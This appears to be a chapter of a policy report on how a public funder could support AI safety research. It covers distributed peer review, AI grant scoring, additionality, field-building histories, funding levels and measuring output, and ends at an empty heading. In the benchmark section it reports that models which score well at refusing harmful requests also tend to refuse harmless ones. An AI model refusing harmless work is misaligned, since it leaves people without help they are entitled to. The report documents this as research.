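The main advantage of distributed review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, is that the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tested it alongside an ordinary panel on 140 proposals. The 323 participating applicants wrote 1,387 reviews, about ten per proposal. If applicants are as reliable as grant reviewers with a single-rater reliability of 0.2, ten reviews combined have a reliability of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for three.

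In one foundation's trial of distributed review, where applicants assess each other's proposals, the applicants recommended ten proposals and a panel recommended eleven. The foundation funded both lists, which overlapped to some extent, according to the LSE Impact Blog (2025). The partial overlap is not evidence against either method, since two independent committees at NeurIPS agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) found that distributed review gave applicants more diverse feedback and a faster decision, but carried risks of gaming, heavy workloads and limited expertise. In a UKRI trial, it more than halved review time, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*. Neither trial has shown whether applicants choose better research than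 panels do.

Applicants have an obvious incentive to mark down their rivals. In UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), the rules for a current call remove most of it:

- UKRI divides the applications into two pools. Applicants in one pool review only the other, so a harsh score cannot improve the ranking of the reviewer's own proposal.
- No two teams review each other, and nobody reviews an application from their own institution.
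- Each team reviews about eight proposals within four weeks. If it misses the deadline without a good excuse, UKRI rejects its application.
- Moderators look for unjustified scores. They can advise UKRI to exclude a review, and UKRI can stop the application of a reviewer who tries to game the system.

These rules deal with selfishness but not with sincere disagreement between schools of thought. If two-thirds of the applicants belong to one school, about two-thirds of the reviewers will too. An AI safety funder could draw half of each proposal's reviewers from outside the majority school, or rank each school's proposals separately.

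Two other problems are worse in AI safety than elsewhere. Every proposal goes to several competing teams, so the funder would have to remove hazardous proposals before sending any out. The reviewing workload is also harder for some applicants than others. UKRI lets two team members share the reviews because it recognises that the work can be hard for part-time and early-career applicants, but an independent researcher has nobody to share it with. To justify its decisions, a public funder would need to publish the allocation rules, let applicants challenge a review that ignored the criteria, and have its own staff check the winners for conflicts of interest and possible harm.

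Despite these unknowns, UKRI announced in September 2026 that it would use distributed review more widely. This is one of eight measures meant to help it at least halve grant processing times by 2031. Another gives program directors more freedom to choose how to assess proposals.

### Applications written with AI

The measures are partly a response to rising demand. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports increases in applications ranging from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers attribute a significant part of this to AI, because the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT launched.

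The timing suggests that chatbots may have contributed to the rise in applications, but grants have also become scarcer. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it funded halved, which implies that the success rate fell by about 70%. Researchers who are rejected more often have to apply more often, whether or not they use a chatbot, and the seven years began before chatbots were in common use.

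There is less evidence about research quality. Times Higher Education's *AI helped researchers win NIH grants. Will science suffer?* (2026) reports on an analysis of thousands of NSF and NIH applications, including some that were rejected. A higher success rate does not show that AI improves the research, because it may only make an ordinary idea more persuasive. A polished proposal is now weaker evidence that the applicant understands the plan. UKRI intends to use interviews for higher-risk awards, which would help test that understanding. An AI safety funder could question finalists for 20 minutes about why their experiment might fail.

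### Machine scores

AI can also review proposals, and two studies have compared its scores with experts' scores. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 recent UK applications. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) used Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
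|---|---|
| Yusuf: best model and average reviewer score | 0.26 |
| Yusuf: best model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Yusuf: two reviewers | 0.24 |
| Yusuf: best model and one panel member | 0.14 |
| Yusuf: two panel members | 0.38 |
| Sandström: models and average expert score | 0.22 |

The best model therefore predicted a reviewer's score nearly as well as another reviewer did, but it predicted a panel member's score much less accurately than another panel member did. Both studies used small or medium-sized models with downloadable weights. The best current systems are far stronger and would probably do better.

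Yusuf suggests using AI to find the weakest proposals for early rejection. If the model's and reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 implies that a model rejecting half of all proposals would reject about 32% of those that reviewers would have put in the top tenth. A single human reviewer rejecting half would reject about 26% of the top tenth, measured against the average of three other reviewers. This comparison weakens the objection that the model is too inaccurate, though nobody would let a single human reviewer reject half the proposals.

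In 2026, CRANE, a UK network of cybersecurity academics, similarly used AI to reject half of the proposals in a UKRI-funded call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026), which would cancel most of the time saved.

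Other funders have been more cautious. The Australian Research Council banned generative AI from peer review in 2023, after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. UKRI's rules for distributed review let reviewers use AI to polish their language, but not to read, summarise or judge an application. A funder can hardly check whether reviewers follow these rules. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, in which an algorithm flags immature proposals for a human overseer to consider removing.

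UKRI plans to begin with a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. A public AI safety funder should do the same before it lets a model influence live decisions, and should check the results separately for each school of thought. Human reviewers have different prejudices, which partly cancel out, but if one model reads every proposal and marks down an unfamiliar approach, every applicant who uses that approach will be at a disadvantage.

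## Whether new money brings researchers into a neglected field

A funder can choose well among its applicants and still achieve little if the winners would have done the same work without the grant. Such grants have little additionality. In a popular field, additionality is easy to overestimate because every award leads to something the funder can list as safety research. A targeted grant, which is restricted to a topic the funder has chosen, can have four different effects.

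| Effect | Example | Without the grant |
|---|---|---|
| New work by people in the field | An interpretability group hires a postdoc and runs an extra study | The group does less |
| Entry by outsiders | A complexity theorist starts proving results about debate | The theorist stays in complexity theory |
| Relabelling | A group describes a paper it had already planned as safety research | The same paper appears under another description |
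| Replacement | A public grant pays for a project that a foundation was about to fund | The same project runs on private money |

Suppose a call funds 20 projects. Six are new work by people already in the field, two are new work by outsiders, seven are existing work relabelled as safety research, and five are projects a foundation would have paid for. The annual report would list 20 safety projects, but only eight exist because of the call. The five that replace foundation funding are not a complete waste, since the foundation keeps its money and may fund something else. The Fast Grants survey showed that asking grantees does not separate new work from relabelled work or replaced funding.

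### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best evidence on whether money draws outsiders into a field comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), which studied NIH. Most NIH money goes to projects that scientists think up themselves, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a topic and issues a request for applications. NIH staff told Myers that they used these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where NIH had no active grants. The director of its mental health institute said one purpose was to open up "fields that have been relatively neglected", which is what an AI safety funder wants to do.

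To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each request with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm developed to find related articles in a biomedical database. The similarity of texts *a* and *b* is the sum, over all topics *j*, of

*w*<sub>ja</sub> × *w*<sub>jb</sub>, where *w*<sub>jx</sub> = *λ*<sub>jx</sub> × √(1/*f*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *λ* rises with how often the topic occurs in the text, and *f* is how common the topic is in the whole literature. A shared topic that is 100 times rarer than another adds 100 times as much to the score.

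Myers then estimated how similarity and money affected the decision to apply, using 20 million scientist-request pairs. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given request. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised that chance four to seven times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money did. Only the lower figure adjusts for the extra competitors that a bigger budget attracts. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had an effect roughly 100 times as large as being at the 80th.

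The ratio of the effect of money to the effect of similarity implies that scientists needed about four times the funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project of average similarity would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The fourfold increase is only enough to move the virologist from the dengue project to the HIV-relative project.

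NIH paid far less than this estimate. The same scientist got about 22% more from a targeted award than from an open one in the first year, and about 12% more over the whole award, so it is unsurprising that most applicants already worked close to the topic. The estimate may overstate how much extra money it takes to draw scientists to a distant topic, because NIH tends to target topics that scientists have avoided, perhaps for reasons other than distance. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost.

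Winning a grant may also change a scientist's direction less than one would expect. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) compared the text of 21 targeted calls from a Swedish foundation with the titles and abstracts of applicants' papers from the five years before and after each call. Applicants moved towards the topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than similar scientists who had not applied, but winners moved no more than rejected applicants. Only 152 applications won, so the study could have missed a modest effect of winning.

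Mancuso and Broström had expected that applying would itself lead researchers to change topic, by giving them new ideas and collaborators. If it does, a funder could attract newcomers cheaply with workshops and small grants for writing proposals. But scientists may also apply because they already plan to change topic, in which case the call did not cause the change. Matching researchers on five years of earlier papers removes differences in their past work, but not in their plans. Mancuso and Broström also report that the winners in Myers's data drifted away from the topic again after a few years. A one-off call for AI safety proposals could therefore produce a burst of papers but few researchers who stay in the field.

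### Drawing a theorist into alignment research

Suppose a funder wants a machine learning theorist to work on debate, proving when a judge can trust the winning side. The theorist now proves how well algorithms perform on data they have not seen, and could apply for $150,000 a year to continue that work. With a 25% chance of success, the expected funding is $37,500 a year. If the move is one standard deviation and Myers's estimate applies, the funder has to offer four times that, or an expected $150,000 a year.

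| Chance of winning | Grant per year | Cost of each three-year grant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $600,000 | $1.8 million |
| 50% | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $450,000 |

A theorist who cares only about expected funding would value all three offers equally, but the last one funds four times as many theorists on the same budget. Real theorists would probably prefer the last offer, since they have no laboratory to pay for and may not know how to spend $600,000 a year. A funder could approximate that offer by inviting short notes, rejecting most of them within days, and funding nearly everyone it asks for a full proposal.

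The fourfold figure could be too high for AI safety. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a theorist can change problems without buying anything. The figure also describes a typical scientist, and a funder needs only the most willing few. Someone who already reads alignment papers in the evenings might move for an ordinary grant, but the people who are cheapest to recruit also tend to be the most likely to move without one.

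A theorist who moves into a neglected field may lose standing. A recent study documents a "pivot penalty", in which research has less impact the further scientists venture from their earlier work. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the study's data but argues that it neglects the benefits of moving and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. A funder that judged newcomers on citations after three years would add to their risk.

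Because similarity to researchers' existing work matters so much more to them than money, rewording the call may be the cheapest change a funder can make. A call for "alignment research" sounds remote to most theorists. A call for proofs about how a weak verifier can check a strong prover describes some of the same problems in terms that complexity theorists already use. But it may also attract people who planned to prove those theorems anyway and will only add a paragraph about AI to their proposals.

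Coefficient Giving, a private funder, is already testing this approach. It recently approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. At the prices in the table, $10 million would pay for either 5 or 22 theorists, depending on how certain the offer was.

### Two fields that funders helped to build

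Deliberate field-building has worked before. Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) concludes that obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, courses, professorships and research centres, often work. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it partly to guide the foundation's AI grants.

Foundations and other early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. One of the field's first institutes grew to 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 US medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and they taught it largely from textbooks written by bioethicists.

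The grants were only part of the reason US bioethics grew. Heart transplants and research scandals had created a demand for ethical advice, and the American Medical Association had declined to supply it. European countries had similar transplants and scandals, but their medical societies kept control of the subject and bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. Muehlhauser thinks the US field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, but says it is hard to know. AI safety today looks more like the European case in one respect, because AI companies have not left the subject to outsiders.

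Funders can make it easier for researchers to change fields, as they did in law and economics, the study of legal rules with economic methods. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, raised money for courses lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and for fellowships that put economists through law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts. Foundations then gave the field at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, much of it for programs at elite law schools, and other schools copied these programs. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of Manne's seminars.

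Newcomers also found quick rewards. One future dean recalled that a major law review accepted some of his articles within four days of his having the idea. AI safety may offer similar rewards in areas where few people have worked, but less so where researchers disagree about whether a result matters. Both histories describe successes that somebody thought worth recording, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed.

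### Nanotechnology without its founders

Molecular nanotechnology disappointed its founders. From the mid-1980s, Eric Drexler and a small group of advocates proposed machines that would build objects atom by atom. They wrote for the general public before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of chemists, whose help they needed. When the US government set up a large nanotechnology program, it mostly left Drexler out and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

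Counting grant titles, a usual measure of a funding program's success, cannot separate new research from relabelling. The number of NSF grants with "nano" in the title rose from a few dozen at most in the late 1980s to almost 600 in 2003. But *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004) points out that some fifteen years earlier people would have called such ideas synthetic chemistry or materials science. Some of the growth was surely new research, but some was relabelling.

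Muehlhauser warns that Drexler's ideas may have failed to attract support simply because they were not feasible, in which case the government spent its money well. Either way, a public program can grow rapidly while the question that inspired it receives almost no funding. In AI safety, a broad call for "trustworthy AI" would probably attract many established groups that work on accuracy and reliability, but few people who study whether a model is deceiving its supervisors. Separate budgets for the areas that the funder considers neglected would limit this, provided that reviewers read the proposals closely enough to notice when applicants have relabeled their existing work.

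### A billion dollars a year

Private spending on AI safety has grown so fast that older descriptions of the field's poverty are out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments for technical AI safety, security and field-building:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected, including $352 million in August alone |

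Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research. Resolution started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

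Public money is much scarcer than philanthropic money. The UK government's AI Security Institute says its international Alignment Project has £27 million for alignment research. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August.

Companies' spending is harder to estimate, partly because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Arb Research counted about 500 people working on iterative alignment. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, which is only a guess, companies would be spending about half a billion dollars a year on that approach alone.

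### Whether money is still the scarce resource

Coefficient Giving says that it still turns down many good proposals, which suggests that more money would help. It also says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that money would help less than one might hope. Coefficient Giving names its own staff time as the main limit on its impact. The terms of Resolution's grant also suggest that money is not the only limit, because Resolution will receive about a third of the grant only if it can hire enough people and use enough computing power.

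Money can solve some of these shortages. Funders can buy computing power, and Resolution plans to spend heavily on it. They can also hire researchers away from companies, though Resolution says it will not match the shares that leading AI companies offer. But if few people can lead a research group, much of the new money will go into higher pay for those who already do.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that all spending goes on pay, and that 1% higher pay brings *e*% more senior researchers into the field. Doubling the spending then multiplies their number by

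2<sup>*e*/(1 + *e*)</sup>

If *e* is 1, the field gets 41% more senior researchers. If *e* is 0.25, it gets 15% more, and their pay rises by 74%. Nobody has measured *e* for AI safety. Myers's results suggest that *e* is low among established scientists, at least in the short run, and higher among people who already do similar work.

A shortage of access to the most advanced models is different, because a company can refuse access at any price. There is less evidence that this shortage is holding the field back. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Resolution mentions it among its limits, although a small university group would presumably have more trouble getting access. A government could negotiate access for all its grantees at once, or require companies to provide it if they want to participate in a public program.

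The field as a whole no longer fits the definition of neglected very well, at least for money. Parts of it still do, such as topics and universities that a few private funders do not know. Some of those funders rely on the same donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one fund that depends on the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, and another, announced in 2026, that got its first money from several sources, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. An applicant who does not convince these few donors' advisers may have no other source of funding.

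A public funder should therefore consider which shortage its grants relieve. Adding money to projects that Coefficient Giving has already examined and likes mostly replaces private money that the foundation lacks the staff to spend elsewhere. A funder that finds and evaluates other projects itself adds scarce staff time. It can also train people, but a doctoral student who starts now will take about five years to finish, which is too late if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may. Short courses like Manne's, for people who can already do difficult research, would produce results sooner.

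### The case for a distinct public role

The strongest reason for public money is that it is independent of AI companies, while philanthropy is likely to become less so. Resolution expects large new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Much of that wealth would depend on the value of the companies whose products the grantees study. Even if donors never interfere, a researcher who hopes for a grant renewal may hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt the donors.

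Public funding does not guarantee independence from industry. The backers of the UK's Alignment Project, for example, include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. A public funder can accept such help, particularly computing power, but should keep companies out of decisions about who gets grants and what grantees may publish.

Governments could also fund professorships and basic theory that would produce results over a decade. This would balance the approach of one team at Coefficient Giving, which plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years and wants money to reach organisations quickly, while the funder's other teams hedge. However, public budgets are not always steady. The US Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then largely stopped increasing it. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how laboratories then came under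 pressure to cut staff and NIH cut the number of principal investigators it employed by 9%. The article draws on the economic principle that the best path to a larger stock of capital depends on the cost of adjusting. Training researchers is slow and costly, so a funder would do better to promise modest growth for ten years than a surge it cannot sustain.

Public money suits universities because they train the people other employers want to hire. Private funders support universities too. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists a $500,000 award from Schmidt Sciences to three of the university's faculty for AI safety research. But such grants end after a few years, and a university will seldom create a permanent post because of one. Public agencies already pay for posts and doctoral training at many universities, including some without connections to the existing AI safety community. They can also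 require grantees to share results and tools that a company may prefer to keep private, but they should not require full publication of research that would help attackers.

One argument against a public role is that government grants take longer. Coefficient Giving approved funding for the mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, while an NSF grant normally takes about ten months. A new public program would also have to hire evaluators from the same small group of experts that private funders are trying to recruit, so part of the staff time it added would be taken from those funders.

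Another objection is that politics can influence what public programs fund. Myers notes that Congress regularly uses the bills that set NIH's budget to request research on particular topics, and that the diseases it mentions often turn up in NIH's targeted calls. Lobbying by patient groups influences which diseases Congress mentions. AI companies can lobby too, and a new government may redefine safety to mean national security or the removal of political bias from chatbots. A foundation's board can also change its priorities, but elections don't determine who sits on it.

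These objections are strongest against using public money for large, urgent projects that a foundation can approve in six weeks. They are weaker against paying for university posts, retraining researchers from neighbouring fields, and testing companies' safety claims. These activities need years of support or independence from the industry more than a quick decision.

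## Measuring output when a field has no agreed standards

A public funder that pays for years of work has to show what the work achieved, but AI safety researchers disagree about what counts as an achievement. The funder can still measure something useful if it first decides what the measure is for.

| Purpose | What the measure has to do | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing grantees | Compare individual applicants fairly | Applicants learn to produce whatever the funder counts |
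| Judging a program | Compare grantees with similar people who got no grant | The program takes credit for talent it merely selected |
| Justifying a budget | Give legislators and auditors an account they can check | The funder lists its successes and leaves out the failures |

A measure can be too noisy to compare individual applicants but good enough to compare programs. Suppose experts' ratings of a finished project are typically off by 2 points on a ten-point scale. Such ratings cannot separate two applicants whose past projects differ by a point. But if the errors are independent, the average rating of 100 projects in a program is off by only about 0.2 points.

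### What citation databases leave out

A paper's citation count is the number of later works in a database that list the paper in their references. It measures how much attention the paper got from other authors, including those who cited it to disagree.

Much AI safety work never appears in databases of published papers. Researchers post arguments and early results on forums such as LessWrong. A team that builds a test for dangerous capabilities may release only code and a web page, and companies keep many of their evaluations and methods private. University groups routinely publish papers, but independent researchers and small non-profits often don't, so a funder that counts papers will tend to shift money towards universities without having decided to.

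Paper counts have also lost much of their meaning since AI systems began to write papers. The preprint server arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. According to Avasthi (2026), that was twice as many as two years earlier, and submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold. At the start of October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month.

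If a safety group doubled its output over those two years, its share of new AI papers would therefore have fallen by two-thirds. Citation counts have inflated too, because the number of new AI papers each month that might cite a 2024 paper is now about six times as high. A funder can correct for most of this by ranking each paper against others on the same topic from the same year.

Some of the extra papers have value. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found substantially more machine-generated text in both review articles and other papers, but detecting such text doesn't show whether the underlying research is sound. Avasthi, who opposes the cap, argues that people with AI tools can now go from question to result in days, and that this is still human science. Even if that is right, the number of papers is no longer a good measure of how much work a grant paid for.

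### Novel papers get their citations late

Evaluators usually count citations over two or three years, which puts unusual work at a disadvantage. The best-known evidence is *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017), which followed 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. The study classed a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher when the paired journals had little in common. Only 11% of papers made any new pairing. Highly novel papers were those scoring in the top 1% of their field.

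Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), summarising the working-paper version of their study, report that over 14 years the odds of a highly novel paper reaching the most cited 1% of its field were 40% higher than for a comparable paper with no new pairing. Highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took more than nine years to reach that point. The extra citations came mostly from other fields, and highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers).

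The gains among HHMI's investigators were similarly slow to appear, which is a good reason to distrust a verdict based on three years of citations. But novelty gives any single paper only a small advantage. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a highly novel paper with 40% higher odds has a chance of about 1.4%. A program with 40 grants could not detect that difference.

The delay may be shorter in AI, where researchers post papers immediately and cite one another within weeks, but nobody seems to have measured it. The novelty score depends on which journals a paper cites, so it would work badly for AI safety papers, which mostly cite preprints, conference papers and web pages.

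### Indices of disruption and novelty

Some researchers have tried to replace plain citation counts with indices of whether a paper changed its field. The most popular is the disruption index, which began as a measure for patents. It is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it built on:

*D* = (*N*<sub>i</sub> − *N*<sub>j</sub>) / (*N*<sub>i</sub> + *N*<sub>j</sub> + *N*<sub>k</sub>)

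Here *N*<sub>i</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*<sub>j</sub> the number that cite both, and *N*<sub>k</sub> the number that cite only the references. With counts of 60, 20 and 120, the index is 40/200, or 0.2.

In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested the original disruption index and seven variants on 10.7 million papers. They measured how often each index scored a randomly chosen celebrated paper, such as one behind a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, above a randomly chosen ordinary one. On average, the original index did so 47% of the time, the best variant 88%, and the plain citation count 95%, compared with 50% by chance. The best variant also implausibly rated review articles as more disruptive than original research.

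When Zhou and colleagues combined each index with the citation count, hardly any of the combinations improved on the count alone. The exception was the 35 Turing Award papers, for which five indices helped somewhat. The test favours citations, because prize committees reward work that is already famous, and Zhou and colleagues call their choice of prize papers an expedient. There is better evidence for *D* from a survey that asked scholars to name papers that had disrupted their field and papers that had developed it. *D* ranked a disruptive paper above a developing one 83% of the time, according to *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025). But the scholars named extreme cases from memory, while a funder has to compare ordinary projects. A review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), concludes that such indices need more validation before evaluators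 use them.

If a database has no record of a paper's references, *N*<sub>j</sub> and *N*<sub>k</sub> are both zero, and *D* takes its maximum value of 1 as soon as anybody cites the paper. *Dimensions* (2023) found 13 million publications without references in one large database, which made many papers falsely appear disruptive. An AI safety paper that builds mainly on forum posts could also score 1 if the database doesn't record those posts as references.

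Newer tools read the text instead. In a UK competition, 30 teams tried to predict how experts would rate the novelty of 37,480 recent papers. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, reports that the winner was an AI system that reads each paper in full along with its references. More than 41,000 experts supplied the ratings, so most papers had only one or two unless many experts rated several papers. Matching experts may also be too easy a test. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) points out that good papers by human authors tend to be novel, so a tool can match reviewers' novelty scores by detecting quality. Such a tool would fail on well-written papers that contain nothing new, which AI systems can now produce in bulk.

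### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A funder might prefer to judge a grantee's method by whether it raised AI systems' scores on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues showed why such a gain can mislead. They suspected that some safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was, and checked this in three steps.

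1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put every test on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This one number, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation.
3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores.

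The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people like, used as a test of alignment | 0.79 |
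| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The first four benchmarks correlated with general ability at least as strongly as tests of general ability correlated with one another (about 0.68). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They defined "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as safety gains, and listed grant applications among its causes. A grantee who switched to a newer model halfway through a project could report a large improvement on TruthfulQA that was unrelated to the grant.

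A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models get better, which makes a grant for it less valuable even if the property is important. That prediction may fail for systems much stronger than the 26 that Ren and colleagues tested, for instance once people can no longer check the answers. A low correlation also proves little, since a benchmark with random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

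A fairly simple remedy is for grantees to report scores for the same model with and without their method, so that a better model cannot explain the gain. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a norm voluntarily, but a funder can make it a condition of the grant.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content and bias, many of the correlations between benchmarks were near zero or negative. The use of an AI system to grade answers predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, so a grantee could raise one safety score while lowering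 another.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a benchmark's scoring rule can also make its scores misleading. In the R-Judge benchmark, models classify records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe and are scored by a formula called F1. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). With 52.7% unsafe, that is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. They also found that scores on two benchmarks were negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64) but had almost no correlation across 18 (0.02), so a grantee's claim based on a handful of models deserves little weight.

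### Adoption and people trained

When an AI developer builds a grantee's test into its release process, that is some evidence that the test is useful to people outside the field's disputes. But counting adopted methods is not a reliable measure of output, because developers also adopt benchmarks that are cheap to run or make their models look good. For example, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more closely with models' reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result in commercial releases.

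Regulators have less reason than companies do to favour flattering tests, though they may copy the tests companies already use. Adoption is also easy to miss, because a company can use a published method internally without telling anyone. A funder should therefore ask which decision a method changed, for example by delaying a release, and have someone other than the grantee confirm the answer.

Counting the people a program trained avoids disputes about results and suits a field short of researchers. But the count doesn't measure additionality, since many trainees would have entered the field anyway. Nobody knows, for example, how many of the economists whom Manne put through law school would have got academic posts without him. A funder can learn more by comparing the share of trainees doing safety research after three years with the share among applicants who narrowly missed a place. Rival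 schools of thought will disagree about whether a trainee who joins an AI company counts as a success, so the funder should publish where trainees went and let readers judge.

### Looking back at small grants

Evaluators can also wait a few years and judge each grant on everything they can find. Sempere (2021) did this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* for a charitable fund that makes small, speculative grants, many related to AI safety. Working alone, Sempere searched the web for each of 23 grantees at least two years after the award and sorted the grants into five categories.

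| Outcome | Grants | Share of the $803,650 |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

The largest share of the money went to six grants that Sempere could hardly judge. The share of all grants that did at least as well as expected was 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere first assumed that grants with no visible results had failed, then followed up on some and learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A public funder could avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring a short final report.

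The categories also depend on one person's expectations. Sempere left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and no second rater checked the rest. Even the clearest success is hard to interpret. A grantee who makes videos about AI alignment went from about 20,000 views per video to 107,000, but Sempere could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher.

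Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has followed up on his ACX Grants by asking grantees for updates. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) presents these updates, mostly in the grantees' own words, after one year for the second group and three years for the first. Many grantees had not replied, partly because the request went to their spam folders. Those whose projects failed are presumably less keen to answer, so the replies probably make the grants as a whole look more successful than they were.

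In a separate trial, investors paid for 18 small forecasting projects in the hope of selling the credit for any success to a grantmaker. Five judges then valued each project. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that some projects had collapsed and others were worth far more than the investors had predicted. Using five judges is better than using one because a funder can see how far they disagree.

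None of these exercises shows what would have happened without the money. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested also asking rejected applicants whether they made progress anyway.

### Ten projects and three verdicts

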